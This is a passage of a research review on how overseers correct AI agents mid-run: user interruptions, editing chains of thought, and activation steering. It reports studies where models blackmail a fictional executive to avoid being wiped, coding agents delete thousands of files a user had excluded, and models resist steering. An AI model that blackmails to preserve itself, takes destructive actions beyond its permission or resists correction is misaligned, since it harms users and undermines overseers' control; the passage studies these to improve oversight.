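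The numbers in the second column are small because each model solved only 14 to 22 tasks without the update, which left few successes to lose. Across the six models, 20 of these 105 successes became failures when the update was sent, a disruption rate of 19%. For retractions, the rate was 22% (45 of 203). The agent had solved these tasks without the message, so these losses are the closest evidence of harm from interruption itself. They also include ordinary variation between runs, which can't be separated out because nobody ran the uninterrupted agents a second time.

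Zou and colleagues also tested up to three updates in one run, mixing the three kinds. Success rose with every update for five of the six models. Opus, for example, solved 5% of tasks with no updates, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. DeepSeek fell from 21.2% with two updates to 20.6% with three, a difference of one task. Each update gave the agent something it needed, so the rise does not show that agents cope well with frequent interruption. Opus solved 55% of tasks when one addition completed the request and 42% when it took three updates. The initial requests differed, so this is only a hint that splitting instructions across several updates lowers success.

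### Separating the information from the interruption

The uninterrupted agents in InterruptBench usually could not succeed because they lacked a detail that the answer depended on, so Zou and colleagues treat these agents' scores as a lower bound. If a user tells the calendar agent which of two calendars is broken, and success rises from 10% to 50%, the message was worth sending. But the agent might have reached 70% if it had known this from the start, or if the message had been less disruptive.

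Wu and colleagues made the opposite comparison. Their reference models had all the right facts from the beginning, so updates looked harmful, while the agents in InterruptBench started with a faulty request and updates looked helpful. Both results can be true of the same agent. To separate the effects, an experimenter needs four versions of each task:

- A: the complete request, with no interruption
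- B: the complete request, with a message at 60% that repeats a detail already in it
- C: the incomplete request, with the missing detail at 60%
- D: the incomplete request, with no interruption

If each letter stands for the success rate, A − D is the full value of the information and A − B is the cost of being interrupted. B − C is the cost of learning the detail late, after work that assumed something else. InterruptBench measured C − D, which equals

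(A − D) − (A − B) − (B − C)

This is the benefit of the information minus both negative effects, so it can be large and positive even when those effects are large. In version B, a repeated detail can also help as a reminder, as it did in Serval's counting task. A second version of B with a neutral message, such as "carry on", would show whether that had happened. Running A twice would measure ordinary variation.

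In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a control with coding agents. Like Xiao and colleagues, they continued each run twice from a saved point, once with a change to the task or its surroundings and once without. The task could still be completed after every change, but all 17 systems did worse. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 67% without a change and 25% with one, and Claude Fable 5.1's was 62% and 18%. These systems are much newer than those in the other two studies, so the difficulty persists in better models.

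However, the two continuations had different standards of success. An undisturbed agent had to complete the original task, while an agent whose task changed had to complete the new version, preserve any work that was still valid and sometimes gather fresh evidence. The new version may simply be harder, and giving it to a fresh agent from the start would show by how much.

Most of the changes in SWE-Shift were also edits to files, tools or running programs rather than instructions. Newly disclosed requirements were among the changes closest to a user's message. For these, Huang and colleagues gave credit only if both continuations succeeded, or if the agent had already finished before the change. Fable 5.1 scored 16%, Astra scored 15%, and 13 of the 17 systems scored zero.

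The evidence on whether late changes do more harm than early ones is mixed. Across all kinds of change, Astra scored 20 points lower with late changes than with early ones, and Fable scored 15 points lower, while a few weaker systems did slightly better with late changes. In InterruptBench, Opus did better with late updates (57%) than with early ones (47%), and Sonnet did slightly worse. Zou and colleagues conclude that late updates harm smaller models' performance most, but their table lists identical figures for Haiku and DeepSeek at three of the four positions, which looks like a copying error. A late message probably does more harm when it overturns earlier work than when it adds a detail to it.

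### Acknowledging an update without acting on it

An agent can fully accept new information and still base its answer on the old information. In one InterruptBench task, a user wanted to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University. The agent opened the map's directions page, entered downtown Pittsburgh as the starting point and requested a route. The user then asked it to start from Randyland instead. In the failed run, the agent could acknowledge the message, but the "From" field still held the old starting point, so the map kept showing times for the old route and the agent reported them. In the successful run, the agent changed the field and requested a new route before reporting the times.

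This failure is different from self-doubt, and a sentence accepting the update would not prevent it, because the outdated value was in the web form, where no message could change it. If the agent replies that it will now start from Randyland, the overseer still doesn't know what the form contains. It is safer to check the field directly or ask the agent to read it back before it answers.

Old results in an agent's history can mislead it in the same way. If the calendar agent's tests pass and the developer then changes the required time zone, those tests checked a requirement that no longer applies. Huang and colleagues included ten scenarios in which earlier evidence was outdated and the agent had to check again before it edited or finished. No system earned any credit on them. A message that also names the work to redo, such as "the dates are in London time, so rerun the conversion tests",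 leaves the agent less to work out. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes training agents for this directly, using practice runs with messages partway through that teach the agent to keep valid work and revise the rest.

Stopping an agent can leave the same uncertainty. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructed 30 public reports in which coding agents did something their users thought they had ruled out. Stopping the agent often prevented the next step but left files that the user could not trust, and to recover, the user often had to decide which record of the work was accurate. In 16 of the reports, the user noticed the problem only after it had done damage. Yan chose cases with detailed records, so the sample does not show how common such incidents are.

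In one case, a user had told the agent to delete only old files and to show a list first, but it deleted thousands of current notes. The user had treated a written instruction as if the software enforced it. A developer who must be sure that a calendar agent emails nobody should remove its access to email and test that the block works. In three of Yan's 30 cases, users had set up an enforced control and understood it correctly, but it still failed.

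## Rewriting the agent's reasoning

When a user sends a message, the model still has to decide how to use it. Someone who runs the model can also directly edit its *chain of thought*, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts. If the calendar agent has written "The time-zone function must be the cause," the overseer can replace that sentence with "The dates may be stored wrongly" and let the agent continue from there.

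### Cutting, editing and resuming a chain of thought

A model generates each word from the text before it, so changing that text changes what comes next. *Answer Engineering* (Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia, 2026) describes a program that pauses the model, changes a passage, discards the stored calculations from the first changed word onward, and lets the model continue. The model then gives the next words the same probabilities as if it had written the new passage itself. The program must leave out the marker that ends the reasoning, or the model will go straight to its answer.

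In many experiments, researchers also delete everything after the edited passage, since later sentences may depend on it. Like any edit to the history, this does not undo changes the agent has already made to files or websites.

After an idea is deleted from its reasoning, a model may write it again or reach the same answer without it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) counted how many times they had to remove a statement before it stopped reappearing. Some statements disappeared after one to four removals, but central planning statements were more persistent. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single important step often had little effect, and attributes this to redundancy, since the model can recover the correct answer from the other steps.

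If an agent has already reasoned from a false fact, an overseer who deletes only that fact can also leave its influence in place. Macar and colleagues gave a small model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's support for a wrong answer. They picked 40 chains of thought that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and moved them, a sentence at a time, into a prompt that had no hint. The more of the reasoning they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer.

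### Sentences the model could have written itself

Macar and colleagues call an edit *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and *off-policy* otherwise. To make an on-policy edit, they have the model write the next sentence many times from the same point and choose a version with the meaning they want. They write off-policy sentences by hand, or take them from another model's reasoning or a different run of the same model.

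The researchers compared the two in a fictional scenario where an AI assistant at a company reads emails showing that an executive named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. They collected chains of thought in which four open-weight models went on to blackmail him, then inserted short sentences that might discourage this, for instance by expressing doubt or raising an ethical question. One handwritten sentence was "Actually, I'm not sure about this." An on-policy example was "However, that's speculative," which a model wrote after wondering whether Kyle's lover might have his passcode.

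Off-policy sentences barely changed how often the models chose blackmail, whatever their source. On-policy sentences had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated blackmail. The results were similar in a whistleblowing scenario and when the researchers inserted the sentences at random points instead of influential ones.

Macar and colleagues also sorted what the models wrote in the 128 characters after each insertion into three categories: continuing without acknowledging the inserted sentence, acknowledging it but keeping the plan, and changing the plan.

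| Response to the sentence | From another model | Handwritten | From a different run of the same model | Resampled (on-policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail: no effect | 26.1% | 24.5% | 27.6% | 11.4% |
| Blackmail: acknowledged | 9.7% | 10.7% | 10.3% | 21.1% |
| Blackmail: plan changed | 64.2% | 64.7% | 62.0% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing: no effect | 25.7% | 14.0% | 17.8% | 7.1% |
| Whistleblowing: acknowledged | 3.8% | 7.5% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
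| Whistleblowing: plan changed | 70.5% | 78.5% | 77.8% | 87.4% |

The models ignored between 14% and 28% of the off-policy sentences outright. Most of the others changed what the model wrote next, but the change seldom lasted until the final decision. An overseer who used such sentences would therefore fail to correct the agent, which is different from causing a sound run to fail. The table also has no column for untouched reasoning, which sometimes changes direction on its own, so the inserted sentences may not have caused some of these changes of plan.

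A change of plan is not always an improvement either. After one model had written that only Kyle could start the wipe, the researchers inserted "But wait, is this really the right approach?" The model abandoned that reasoning and considered using the affair to have Kyle removed. The researchers had questioned the plan without suggesting a better one, as the developer did with "This approach looks wrong."

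The on-policy sentences were also more relevant to the matter at hand, so their greater effect does not by itself show that models resist text they would not have written. For example, "However, that's speculative" is an objection to a particular idea, while "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to anything. In another test, a second model wrote sentences with access to the first model's word probabilities. These still had less effect than resampled sentences, so making a sentence more probable was not enough to match the effect of resampling.

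The pattern also differed in mathematics, where the models ignored only 9.2% of handwritten sentences but 32.3% of resampled ones. Handwritten sentences also changed the plan more often, in 64.7% of cases compared with 55.1% for resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. Debugging partly resembles both tasks, because a test can show whether a repair works, but choosing the repair depends on the project.

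On-policy editing requires many samples for each edit, and Macar and colleagues consider it better suited to analysis after a run than to live monitoring. It also cannot supply a fact the model doesn't have. If the calendar agent never considers how the dates are stored, none of its samples will contain a sentence about it to choose.

### Recovery after one altered step

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested whether editing a model's reasoning would make it fail a problem it could otherwise solve. They used nine open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and 1,157 problems in mathematics, science and logic that every model had already solved. They cut each model's reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and made one of seven edits. The model then continued eight times from the same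 point. They counted it as robust on that problem if at least five of the eight answers were correct.

In one problem, the model has to find a two-digit number. Putting a 5 in front of it gives a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times the original. In one run, the researchers replaced a step in the model's reasoning with a passage about slavery and the US Constitution. The model responded that the passage was about the Civil War and its problem was about a two-digit number, then went back to work. In another run, they inserted the correct statement that the new number equals 500 plus the original. The model wrote "Wait," then checked the statement and accepted it.

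Most models recovered from nearly every edit. Edits made 10% of the way through did more harm than later ones, and the smallest model was the weakest. Repeated errors did little more damage to the stronger models. On the logic problems, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ-32B's accuracy went from 99.8% after one wrong step to 99.1% after five, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model's fell from 63.4% to 45.6%.

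By contrast, late updates did the most harm in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, probably because there was more work to revise by then. When the reasoning was edited, the earlier work was sound and the model only had to discard the edit, which is probably easier when it has more of its own reasoning to return to.

Recovery could make the reasoning considerably longer, however. The next table gives the median change in reasoning length across the nine models. The last column shows how much more often the models were robust on logic problems when the researchers added "Wait" after an edit at the 10% point.

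| Edit | Change in length | Gain from adding "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| One correct step from another model | +6% | 0.6 points |
| Paraphrase of all the reasoning so far | −37% | 3.0 points |
| Random characters in one step | +18% | 2.2 points |
| Paragraph from Wikipedia | +158% | 3.2 points |
| One wrong step | +16% | 0.9 points |
| Invented mathematical fact | +20% | 1.1 points |
| Opening of unrelated reasoning | +35% | 20.5 points |

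After a Wikipedia paragraph, the increase ranged from 53% to 665% across models. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote about five times as much as usual even after a correct step, so the cut itself may have caused much of its increase. Cutting and resuming its reasoning without any edit would test this. An agent with a limit on time or text could recover but reach the limit before finishing its task.

### Doubt and the effect of paraphrasing

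The models often recovered by first expressing doubt about the preceding text. In unedited reasoning, 15.3% of sentences expressed such doubt. The share rose after most kinds of edit and returned to normal within about five sentences. It rose more after noise and errors than after a correct step. Chains of thought that reached the right answer contained slightly more doubt than those that did not.

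Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. Another model rewrote all the reasoning up to the cut and was told to keep all the information and the order of the steps. Only 6.8% of the rewritten sentences expressed doubt, as did 7.6% of the sentences the original model wrote when it continued. Seven of the nine models then wrote less than usual, while the other two wrote more than three times as much. Of the seven edits, this one lowered accuracy most consistently, although accuracy generally stayed high.

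This comes close to testing unfamiliar wording with the content held constant. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that the paraphrase removed the hesitations that prompt a model to check its work, and that the model continued in the same confident style. On this account, the problem was the confident style of the text rather than its unfamiliar wording. The effect resembles the pattern-copying in the experiments with wrong sums and repeated answers.

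Other explanations are possible. The paraphrase changed all the reasoning up to the cut, while every other edit changed or added a single step. A language model judged 92% to 98% of a sample of paraphrases equivalent to the original, depending on the subject, so a few may have lost something important. If missing doubt were the whole explanation, restoring a little of it might help, but adding "Wait" after a paraphrase raised robustness by only 3 points when the edit came early and 0.2 points when it came late. However, one word may be too little to change the style of a long text. A better test would compare two paraphrases of the same reasoning, one with the expressions of doubt and one without.

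The large gain from "Wait" after an unrelated opening does show that doubt can cause recovery. Such an opening looks like the start of ordinary reasoning, for example "Okay, so I need to consider" followed by a topic such as bias in machine learning. Some models carried on with the new topic, and "Wait" prompted them to return to the question. In a related effect, the experiment by Macar and colleagues found "Wait" 30% less often in reasoning influenced by the misleading hints.

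Overseers sometimes tidy text before passing it to an agent, for instance by summarising a long history. If the summary turns "the time-zone function may be the cause, but I haven't checked the stored dates" into "the time-zone function is the cause", the agent loses its reason to check. No experiment here tested summaries in coding agents, but preserving the uncertainty takes only a few extra words.

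### Whether models can detect an edit

If models resisted edits because they recognised them as foreign, they should be able to report them. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four large open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The researchers changed half of the chains of thought and warned the models that someone might have changed their reasoning. The models were generally only slightly better than chance at identifying the changed chains. On two of the three sets of questions, most results were indistinguishable from guessing even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning. Without the warning, the models did no better than chance.

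The models were about as good at detecting changes in another model's reasoning as in their own. When told that someone had inserted an irrelevant step, they found it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, depending on the model, but they almost never found a paraphrased or missing one. They seem to react to content that doesn't fit the problem rather than to an unfamiliar author. Napa and colleagues expect the best commercial models to do better, but couldn't edit those models' reasoning to test this.

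A model's calculations can differ after text it didn't write, even if the model doesn't report the difference. Von Recum and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to distinguish paraphrased reasoning from the original, and the classifiers were up to 99.6% accurate. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how widely models spread their probability over possible next words. Each of five older chat models was more certain of the next word when reading its own answers than when reading another model's answers to the same questions. The difference was absent in the smallest models tested and largest in those with around 70 billion parameters.

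In one example, Asvin G. and Lindsey asked a model to think of a food and describe it, then started its answer with "Haggis is". The model was less certain in the text that followed than when the question had been about haggis. They conclude that a model is in an "unfamiliar state" when it continues reasoning supplied by someone else. This supports one part of the off-distribution explanation, but they measured certainty on simple questions rather than mistakes, and a less certain model may also be more likely to reconsider.

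### Edits at the very beginning

The good recovery that von Recum and colleagues report contrasts with an earlier result. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, put four kinds of text at the start of a model's reasoning:

- empty rambling
- reasoning about an unrelated question
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question
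- an incorrect solution to the right question

Every kind of inserted reasoning lowered accuracy, in the worst case by 92% of its original level. When asked directly, the larger models could almost always tell that a piece of reasoning was unrelated to the question, but they often continued it when it was presented as their own.

Larger models sometimes did worse. When Yang and colleagues shortened the unrelated reasoning to its first 10% and tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the smallest was about 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Two other model families showed similar patterns.

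These experiments also show that reconsidering does not always help a model recover. Yang and colleagues read 30 of the largest model's successes and 30 of its failures after it was given short unrelated reasoning. In 16 of the successes, the model recognised that it was working on the wrong question. In 29 of the failures, the model also reconsidered, but it rechecked a step of the unrelated problem and never returned to the question it had been asked. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after incorrect solutions and full-length reasoning about an altered question raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points, but accuracy still reached at most about half its normal level.

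Several differences in design could explain the gap. Von Recum and colleagues kept at least the first tenth or so of the model's own reasoning, usually changed one step, and used only problems that every model could solve. Yang and colleagues left the model with no reasoning of its own, often inserted a complete chain of thought, and included questions the model might have failed anyway.

In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) took problems that all 15 of their models had solved in eight out of eight attempts, and inserted a stretch of each model's own reasoning about a different question. On average, the models still solved 74.9% of the mathematics problems and 59.1% of the coding problems. Models can therefore fail to recover even on problems they had solved every time without the insertion.

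The insertion did by far the most harm at the very start of the reasoning. When Li and Goyal kept the first paragraph of the model's own reasoning, in which it typically restates the question, 13 of the 15 models recovered in more than 83.5% of cases on average. That paragraph added no information, since the question was already in the prompt. An overseer who edits an agent's reasoning should leave its statement of the task in place, or write one if it is missing.

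Recovery also varies between models in ways that ordinary test scores don't show. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average score on the mathematics benchmarks, 82.6%, but recovered in only 33.4% of cases, while Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% and recovered in 98.4%. The inserted text came from the model itself, so its style was familiar and only its subject was wrong. Text that resembles the model's own reasoning can evidently be harder to discard than an obvious intrusion like the passage about slavery.

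Correct reasoning from a stronger model helped surprisingly little. For problems that a model solved at most once in eight attempts, Li and Goyal started the model's reasoning with part of a stronger model's correct solution. On the mathematics problems shared by all the models, no model then solved more than 9.2%, even though some of the inserted passages already contained the answer. The models sometimes rejected a correct answer and went on to a wrong one. In coding, the same method gave success rates of up to 47.3%.

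Replacing the model may work better than replacing its reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues had a different model take over after an edit. QwQ-32B was robust on 97.1% of problems when it continued reasoning begun by the 1.5-billion-parameter model. When the small model continued QwQ-32B's reasoning, it was robust on 67.1%, barely more than the 65.3% it achieved with its own reasoning.

### Repairs that do not hold

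Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia edited the same chain of thought many times. They gave a small medical model, Meditron3-8B, invented cases of two kinds of hearing loss. In sudden sensorineural loss, the problem is in the inner ear or nerve, and the patient needs prompt treatment, usually with steroids. In conductive loss, something blocks sound on its way to the inner ear, and steroids are the wrong treatment. Two tuning fork tests help tell them apart. A program checked the model's reasoning against handwritten rules, one of which forbade a diagnosis before the model had interpreted the tests. When the model broke a rule, the program either went back a little and had the model try other continuations, or inserted a prepared phrase. The program made about 17 edits per case.

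On 1,000 sensorineural cases, the edits raised the share of answers that recommended steroids from 25.1% to 83.5%. They rescued 610 of the 749 failures (a recovery rate of 81%) and spoiled 26 of the 251 successes (a disruption rate of 10%), which gives a break-even failure rate of 11%. Correct answers on 1,000 conductive cases also rose, from 58.9% to 77.9%, so the program did not simply push the model towards steroids. But it had a large advantage because the people who wrote its rules knew the right procedure and designed them for this one decision. One rule added a statement that sudden sensorineural loss needs urgent treatment.

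Having the model try other continuations, with no other method, rescued 272 failures in the sensorineural cases but spoiled 120 of the successes, almost half. Prepared phrases alone rescued 88 failures and spoiled 2 successes. As in the blackmail scenario, the model's own alternatives changed more outcomes than text from outside, but here many of the changes were for the worse. The methods dealt with different faults, so this is not a controlled comparison.

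Some repairs did not last. In one run, the model named sensorineural loss as the most likely diagnosis before discussing the tests. The program rejected the sentence, but the model's second and third attempts gave the same diagnosis in slightly different words. Only the fourth began with a neutral description of the patient. In another example, the model started neutrally but soon declared the hearing loss conductive without properly analysing the tests. When the program made it start again, it reached the same conclusion. Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia found that the program often caught such violations repeatedly while the model kept trying to diagnose first.

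Frequent repairs could also damage the reasoning. In a small pilot with a weaker model, which diagnosed sensorineural loss in almost every patient, the program had to intervene much more often. The reasoning sometimes became wordy, repetitive or contradictory, although the final decision usually still followed the rules. Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia suggest that the edits pushed the model into states it would rarely reach by itself. They report no figures for this pilot, but it is the clearest sign in these experiments that repeated editing can destabilise a run, not just fail to change it.

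Correcting the calendar agent could fail in the same way. If the overseer deletes only the sentence that blames the time-zone function, the steps that led to it remain, and the agent may well write it again. A test result that contradicts the diagnosis would give the agent a reason to drop it. In the hearing-loss cases, half of the rejected passages needed at most two alternatives and 80% needed at most six, but 8.7% used up every alternative the program allowed. An overseer can set a similar limit and switch to another kind of correction when the agent keeps repeating the same idea.

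## Steering a model's internal activations

If the calendar agent blames the time-zone function again each time the overseer deletes the sentence, the overseer can instead change the calculations that produce the text. *Activation steering* adds a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to a model's internal activations as it generates text. This requires access to the model itself, so the experiments below use open-weight models, most with fewer than 13 billion parameters. The experiments also test single answers rather than long agent tasks.

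### Building a vector and adding it

Each layer of a model passes its activations to the next. Steering changes the activations at one layer, and later layers use the changed activations.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, built vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. The procedure for one behaviour is as follows:

1. Write five prompts that encourage the behaviour and five that encourage its opposite or a neutral response. Combine each with 20 questions to make 200 examples.
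2. Run the examples through the model and record the activations at layer 15 of 32.
3. Average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the vector v.
4. When the model answers a new question, replace the activation h at that layer with h + αv for each token.

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour. Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of about 4,000. If the activations average (3, 1) for careful answers and (1, 2) for careless ones, v is the difference, (2, −1). With α = 0.5, steering adds (1, −0.5), so an activation of (4, 4) becomes (5, 3.5).

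To make the calendar agent more careful, an overseer could build a steering vector by contrasting answers that check an assumption with answers that act on a first guess. The vector would not give the agent the information that the dates are in London time. Bas and Novak found that steering was good at bringing out tendencies but poor at supplying knowledge. For personality traits, steered answers scored 90.8 out of 100 for showing the trait, compared with 87.9 for prompted answers. For imitations of public figures such as Marie Curie, which require facts about the person, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1.

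### Leaving the region that later layers can read

A common explanation for the damage from strong steering is that it produces activations unlike those the later layers received in training, and those layers handle them badly. This is the internal counterpart of an off-distribution history. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expresses this explanation as a formula.

They make two assumptions. The first is that when a model handles text well, its activations at a given layer stay in or near a limited region. The second is that the later layers read an activation less reliably the further it lies from that region, and that stronger steering moves it further away on average. They call this reliability *validity* and model it as

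D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−p)

Here α₀ is the strength at which validity is highest, L sets how quickly validity falls on either side of that peak, and p sets how steeply it keeps falling. All three have separate values for positive and negative steering.

To measure the effects, Xu and colleagues prepared two answers to each prompt, one showing the target concept and one showing its opposite, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. *Preference* is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the model gives the two answers. *Utility* is the log-odds of their combined probability, and it is meant to capture whether the model can still write a sensible answer of either kind. The formula predicts

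preference = (aα + b) · D(α) + c

utility = u · D(α) + w

where a, b, c, u and w are constants. Steering along v raises preference directly through the term aα, but it affects utility only through the loss of validity.

In an invented example with α₀ = 0, L = 4, p = 1, a = 1 and both b and c at zero, validity is 0.8 at strength 1, 0.5 at strength 2 and 0.2 at strength 4. Preference at those strengths is 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8. Doubling the strength from 2 to 4 therefore weakens the intended behaviour and damages the text more. In Bas and Novak's data, the trait likewise became stronger and then weaker as they raised α, while coherence fell throughout.

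Xu and colleagues measured preference and utility in two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. Preference rose almost linearly at low steering strengths and then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero steering. In most settings, the fitted curves explained more than 95% of the variation.

The good fit supports the shape of the curves more than the proposed explanation of that shape. The distance from the familiar region enters the formula only through fitted parameters, and each preference curve has up to nine of them, enough to fit many smooth shapes. The measure of utility is also indirect, so a steered model that writes a good review in different words may appear damaged because it gives both prepared reviews less probability.

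### What steering costs

In the tests by Bas and Novak, the coherence of steered answers averaged 49.3 out of 100, compared with about 88 for prompting. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. These averages cover all trials, apparently including steering strengths at which the text became incoherent, so a well-chosen strength should reduce both scores less.

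In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) looked for such strengths. He steered four models towards and away from seven behaviours, 56 combinations in all. For each one, he chose the strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering accuracy on three general tests by more than a set limit. He then tested that same strength on new questions. A setting passed if the behaviour still changed as intended and the loss of accuracy stayed within the limit, both with statistical confidence.

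| Permitted loss of accuracy | Combinations with a usable strength | Settings that held up on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Some of the failures at the 1-point limit may be due to the small number of questions rather than a real loss. The intended effects were real, since random vectors of the same length barely changed the behaviours.

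Staying within the limit on three tests did not protect other abilities. At the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell by 10.2 points on average. GSM8K was tested with only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 combinations. Some steered answers from Llama 3.1 8B had not ended after 4,096 tokens. Steering against hallucination (invented facts) also did not carry over to free-form answers. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average hallucination score was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with it, whichever way Raj steered.

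In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) kept the steering weak enough for the text to stay coherent and looked for unintended changes in 67 behaviours. Depending on the model, between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and measured behaviours showed a side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. Most were small, with a median shift of 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4 over the whole range of steering strengths, but random vectors shifted scores by only about 0.007.

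The side effects were often asymmetric. Steering one model to be more thorough made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Steering the calendar agent to doubt its diagnosis might therefore also make it check fewer files. In 68% to 78% of cases, Ong and colleagues could predict whether a flagged side effect would be an increase or a decrease without steering the model first. These side effects occurred in text that was still fluent, so the drawbacks of steering probably don't come only from activations leaving the familiar region.

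### One strong push or many weak ones

The validity formula treats each token separately and has no term for earlier steering. In a long run, though, one push can affect later tokens in two ways. The steered words become part of the history, and some of the steered calculations may too. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) explains that a model usually stores certain intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, and reuses them when it generates later tokens. If a push changes those results, the change remains after the steering stops.

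A single strong push could therefore do a different kind of damage from a long series of weak ones. A strong push may produce one activation that later layers cannot process properly, though the model may recover at the next token. A weak push may be harmless alone, but hundreds of them could gradually change the text and stored results that the model works from.

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, come closest to testing this. They chose at random whether to steer each token, using a fixed probability. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering half of the tokens gave more than 95% of the reduction in toxic language that steering every token gave. When they steered the model to express fear or sadness, they had to steer about 70% of the tokens to keep three quarters of the effect. In tests on a smaller model, the text became less predictable and more repetitive as they steered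 more of the tokens.

These comparisons show that more steering does more damage, but not that the damage accumulates. The steering strength was the same throughout, so steering half of the tokens also halved the total amount of steering. Each steered token could have done harm independently of the others. The answers were at most 128 tokens long, and each quality score covered a whole answer, so the scores can't be used to tell whether the end was worse than the beginning.

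In another test, Eshraghi and colleagues chose the best steering strength for each share of tokens, and the best strength was higher when they steered fewer tokens. Steering fewer tokens more strongly can apparently replace steering many tokens weakly, at least as long as the text stays fluent. They also tried steering only the first 32 or 64 tokens of the prompt in one block, which usually had less effect than steering tokens at random. But block steering left some answers with no steering at all, so the two methods did not apply the same total amount of steering.

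A direct test would steer two groups of runs by the same total amount over 100 tokens, one with strength 1 at every token and the other with strength 10 at every tenth token. The experimenter would then stop steering and compare both groups' errors over the next 1,000 tokens with those of unsteered runs. Copying the steered text into a fresh, unsteered model would keep the words but discard the stored results, showing whether the words or the stored results cause the later errors.

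Very strong steering can also put a model into a loop. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, used a vector to make Llama 3.1 8B reason for longer or shorter on mathematics problems. At strengths up to 0.5, fewer than 1% of solutions went into loops. Above about 0.8, the model began to repeat the same steps, which made its reasoning longer without making progress on the problem.

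### When the model returns to the task anyway

Steering does not always throw a model off course, even when the steering continues to the end of the answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain tasks such as organising a closet, while steering them towards an unrelated topic at every token. They took the steering vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features, some of which match a recognisable topic. They set the steering strength so that a model's first attempts at an answer averaged 30 out of 100.

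Llama-3.3-70B, the largest of the five, broke off and started again in 7.4% of 4,877 answers, typically with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right". In 3.8% of answers, it started again and its last attempt was better than its first. The four smaller models did this in fewer than 1% of answers. None of the 7,892 answers without steering included a restart.

In one case, the question was how to calculate a probability and the vector represented positions of the human body. The model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly sound explanation of probability, which raised its score from 0 to 75. The new attempt still made a stray reference to Snell's law, a rule about how light bends.

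McKenzie and colleagues then copied the beginnings of such answers into the same model without steering. The unsteered model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering, and about 95% of its restarts improved the answer, compared with about half under steering. So the off-topic text alone is enough to prompt a restart, and continued steering makes restarts rarer and less successful.

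After a restart, the model has some relevant text to continue from, which could help it stay on the subject. To measure this, the researchers scored three kinds of steered text for relevance:

- text with no earlier answer to continue from: 8.7
- text that continued a relevant passage written without steering: 30.4
- text that the model wrote after its own restart: 54.5

Having relevant text in the history therefore accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The wording of the model's own correction may explain some of the rest. Selection may too, because the restart appears to have already improved the answer in these cases.

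The same resistance could weaken a correction that the overseer wants, since the model cannot distinguish helpful steering from harmful steering. But McKenzie and colleagues only tested steering towards irrelevant topics, which left obvious signs in the text. If an overseer steers the calendar agent towards caution, its text will still be about the calendar and may contain nothing to prompt a restart. When the researchers told Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, the share of answers with a successful restart rose from 3.8% to 14.8%, so an agent with a similar instruction might also resist steering more often.

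### Steering only when a run deviates

An overseer can limit the damage by intervening only when something seems wrong. Sun and colleagues recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B just before each new step of its correct solutions to GSM8K problems. They averaged the activations at each step to get a reference path, and calculated the normal spread around it. When a new solution strayed too far from the path, at one step or in total, their program nudged the activations back towards the average.

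This raised accuracy from 75.4% to 83.0% on problems that took the model six steps, and from 67.7% to 75.4% on those that took seven. Accuracy hardly changed on problems with five or fewer steps. At least 97% of the solutions that were correct without steering stayed correct. The percentages are consistent with 13 more correct answers among 171 six-step problems and 5 more among 65 seven-step problems, so the second gain in particular is based on few cases.

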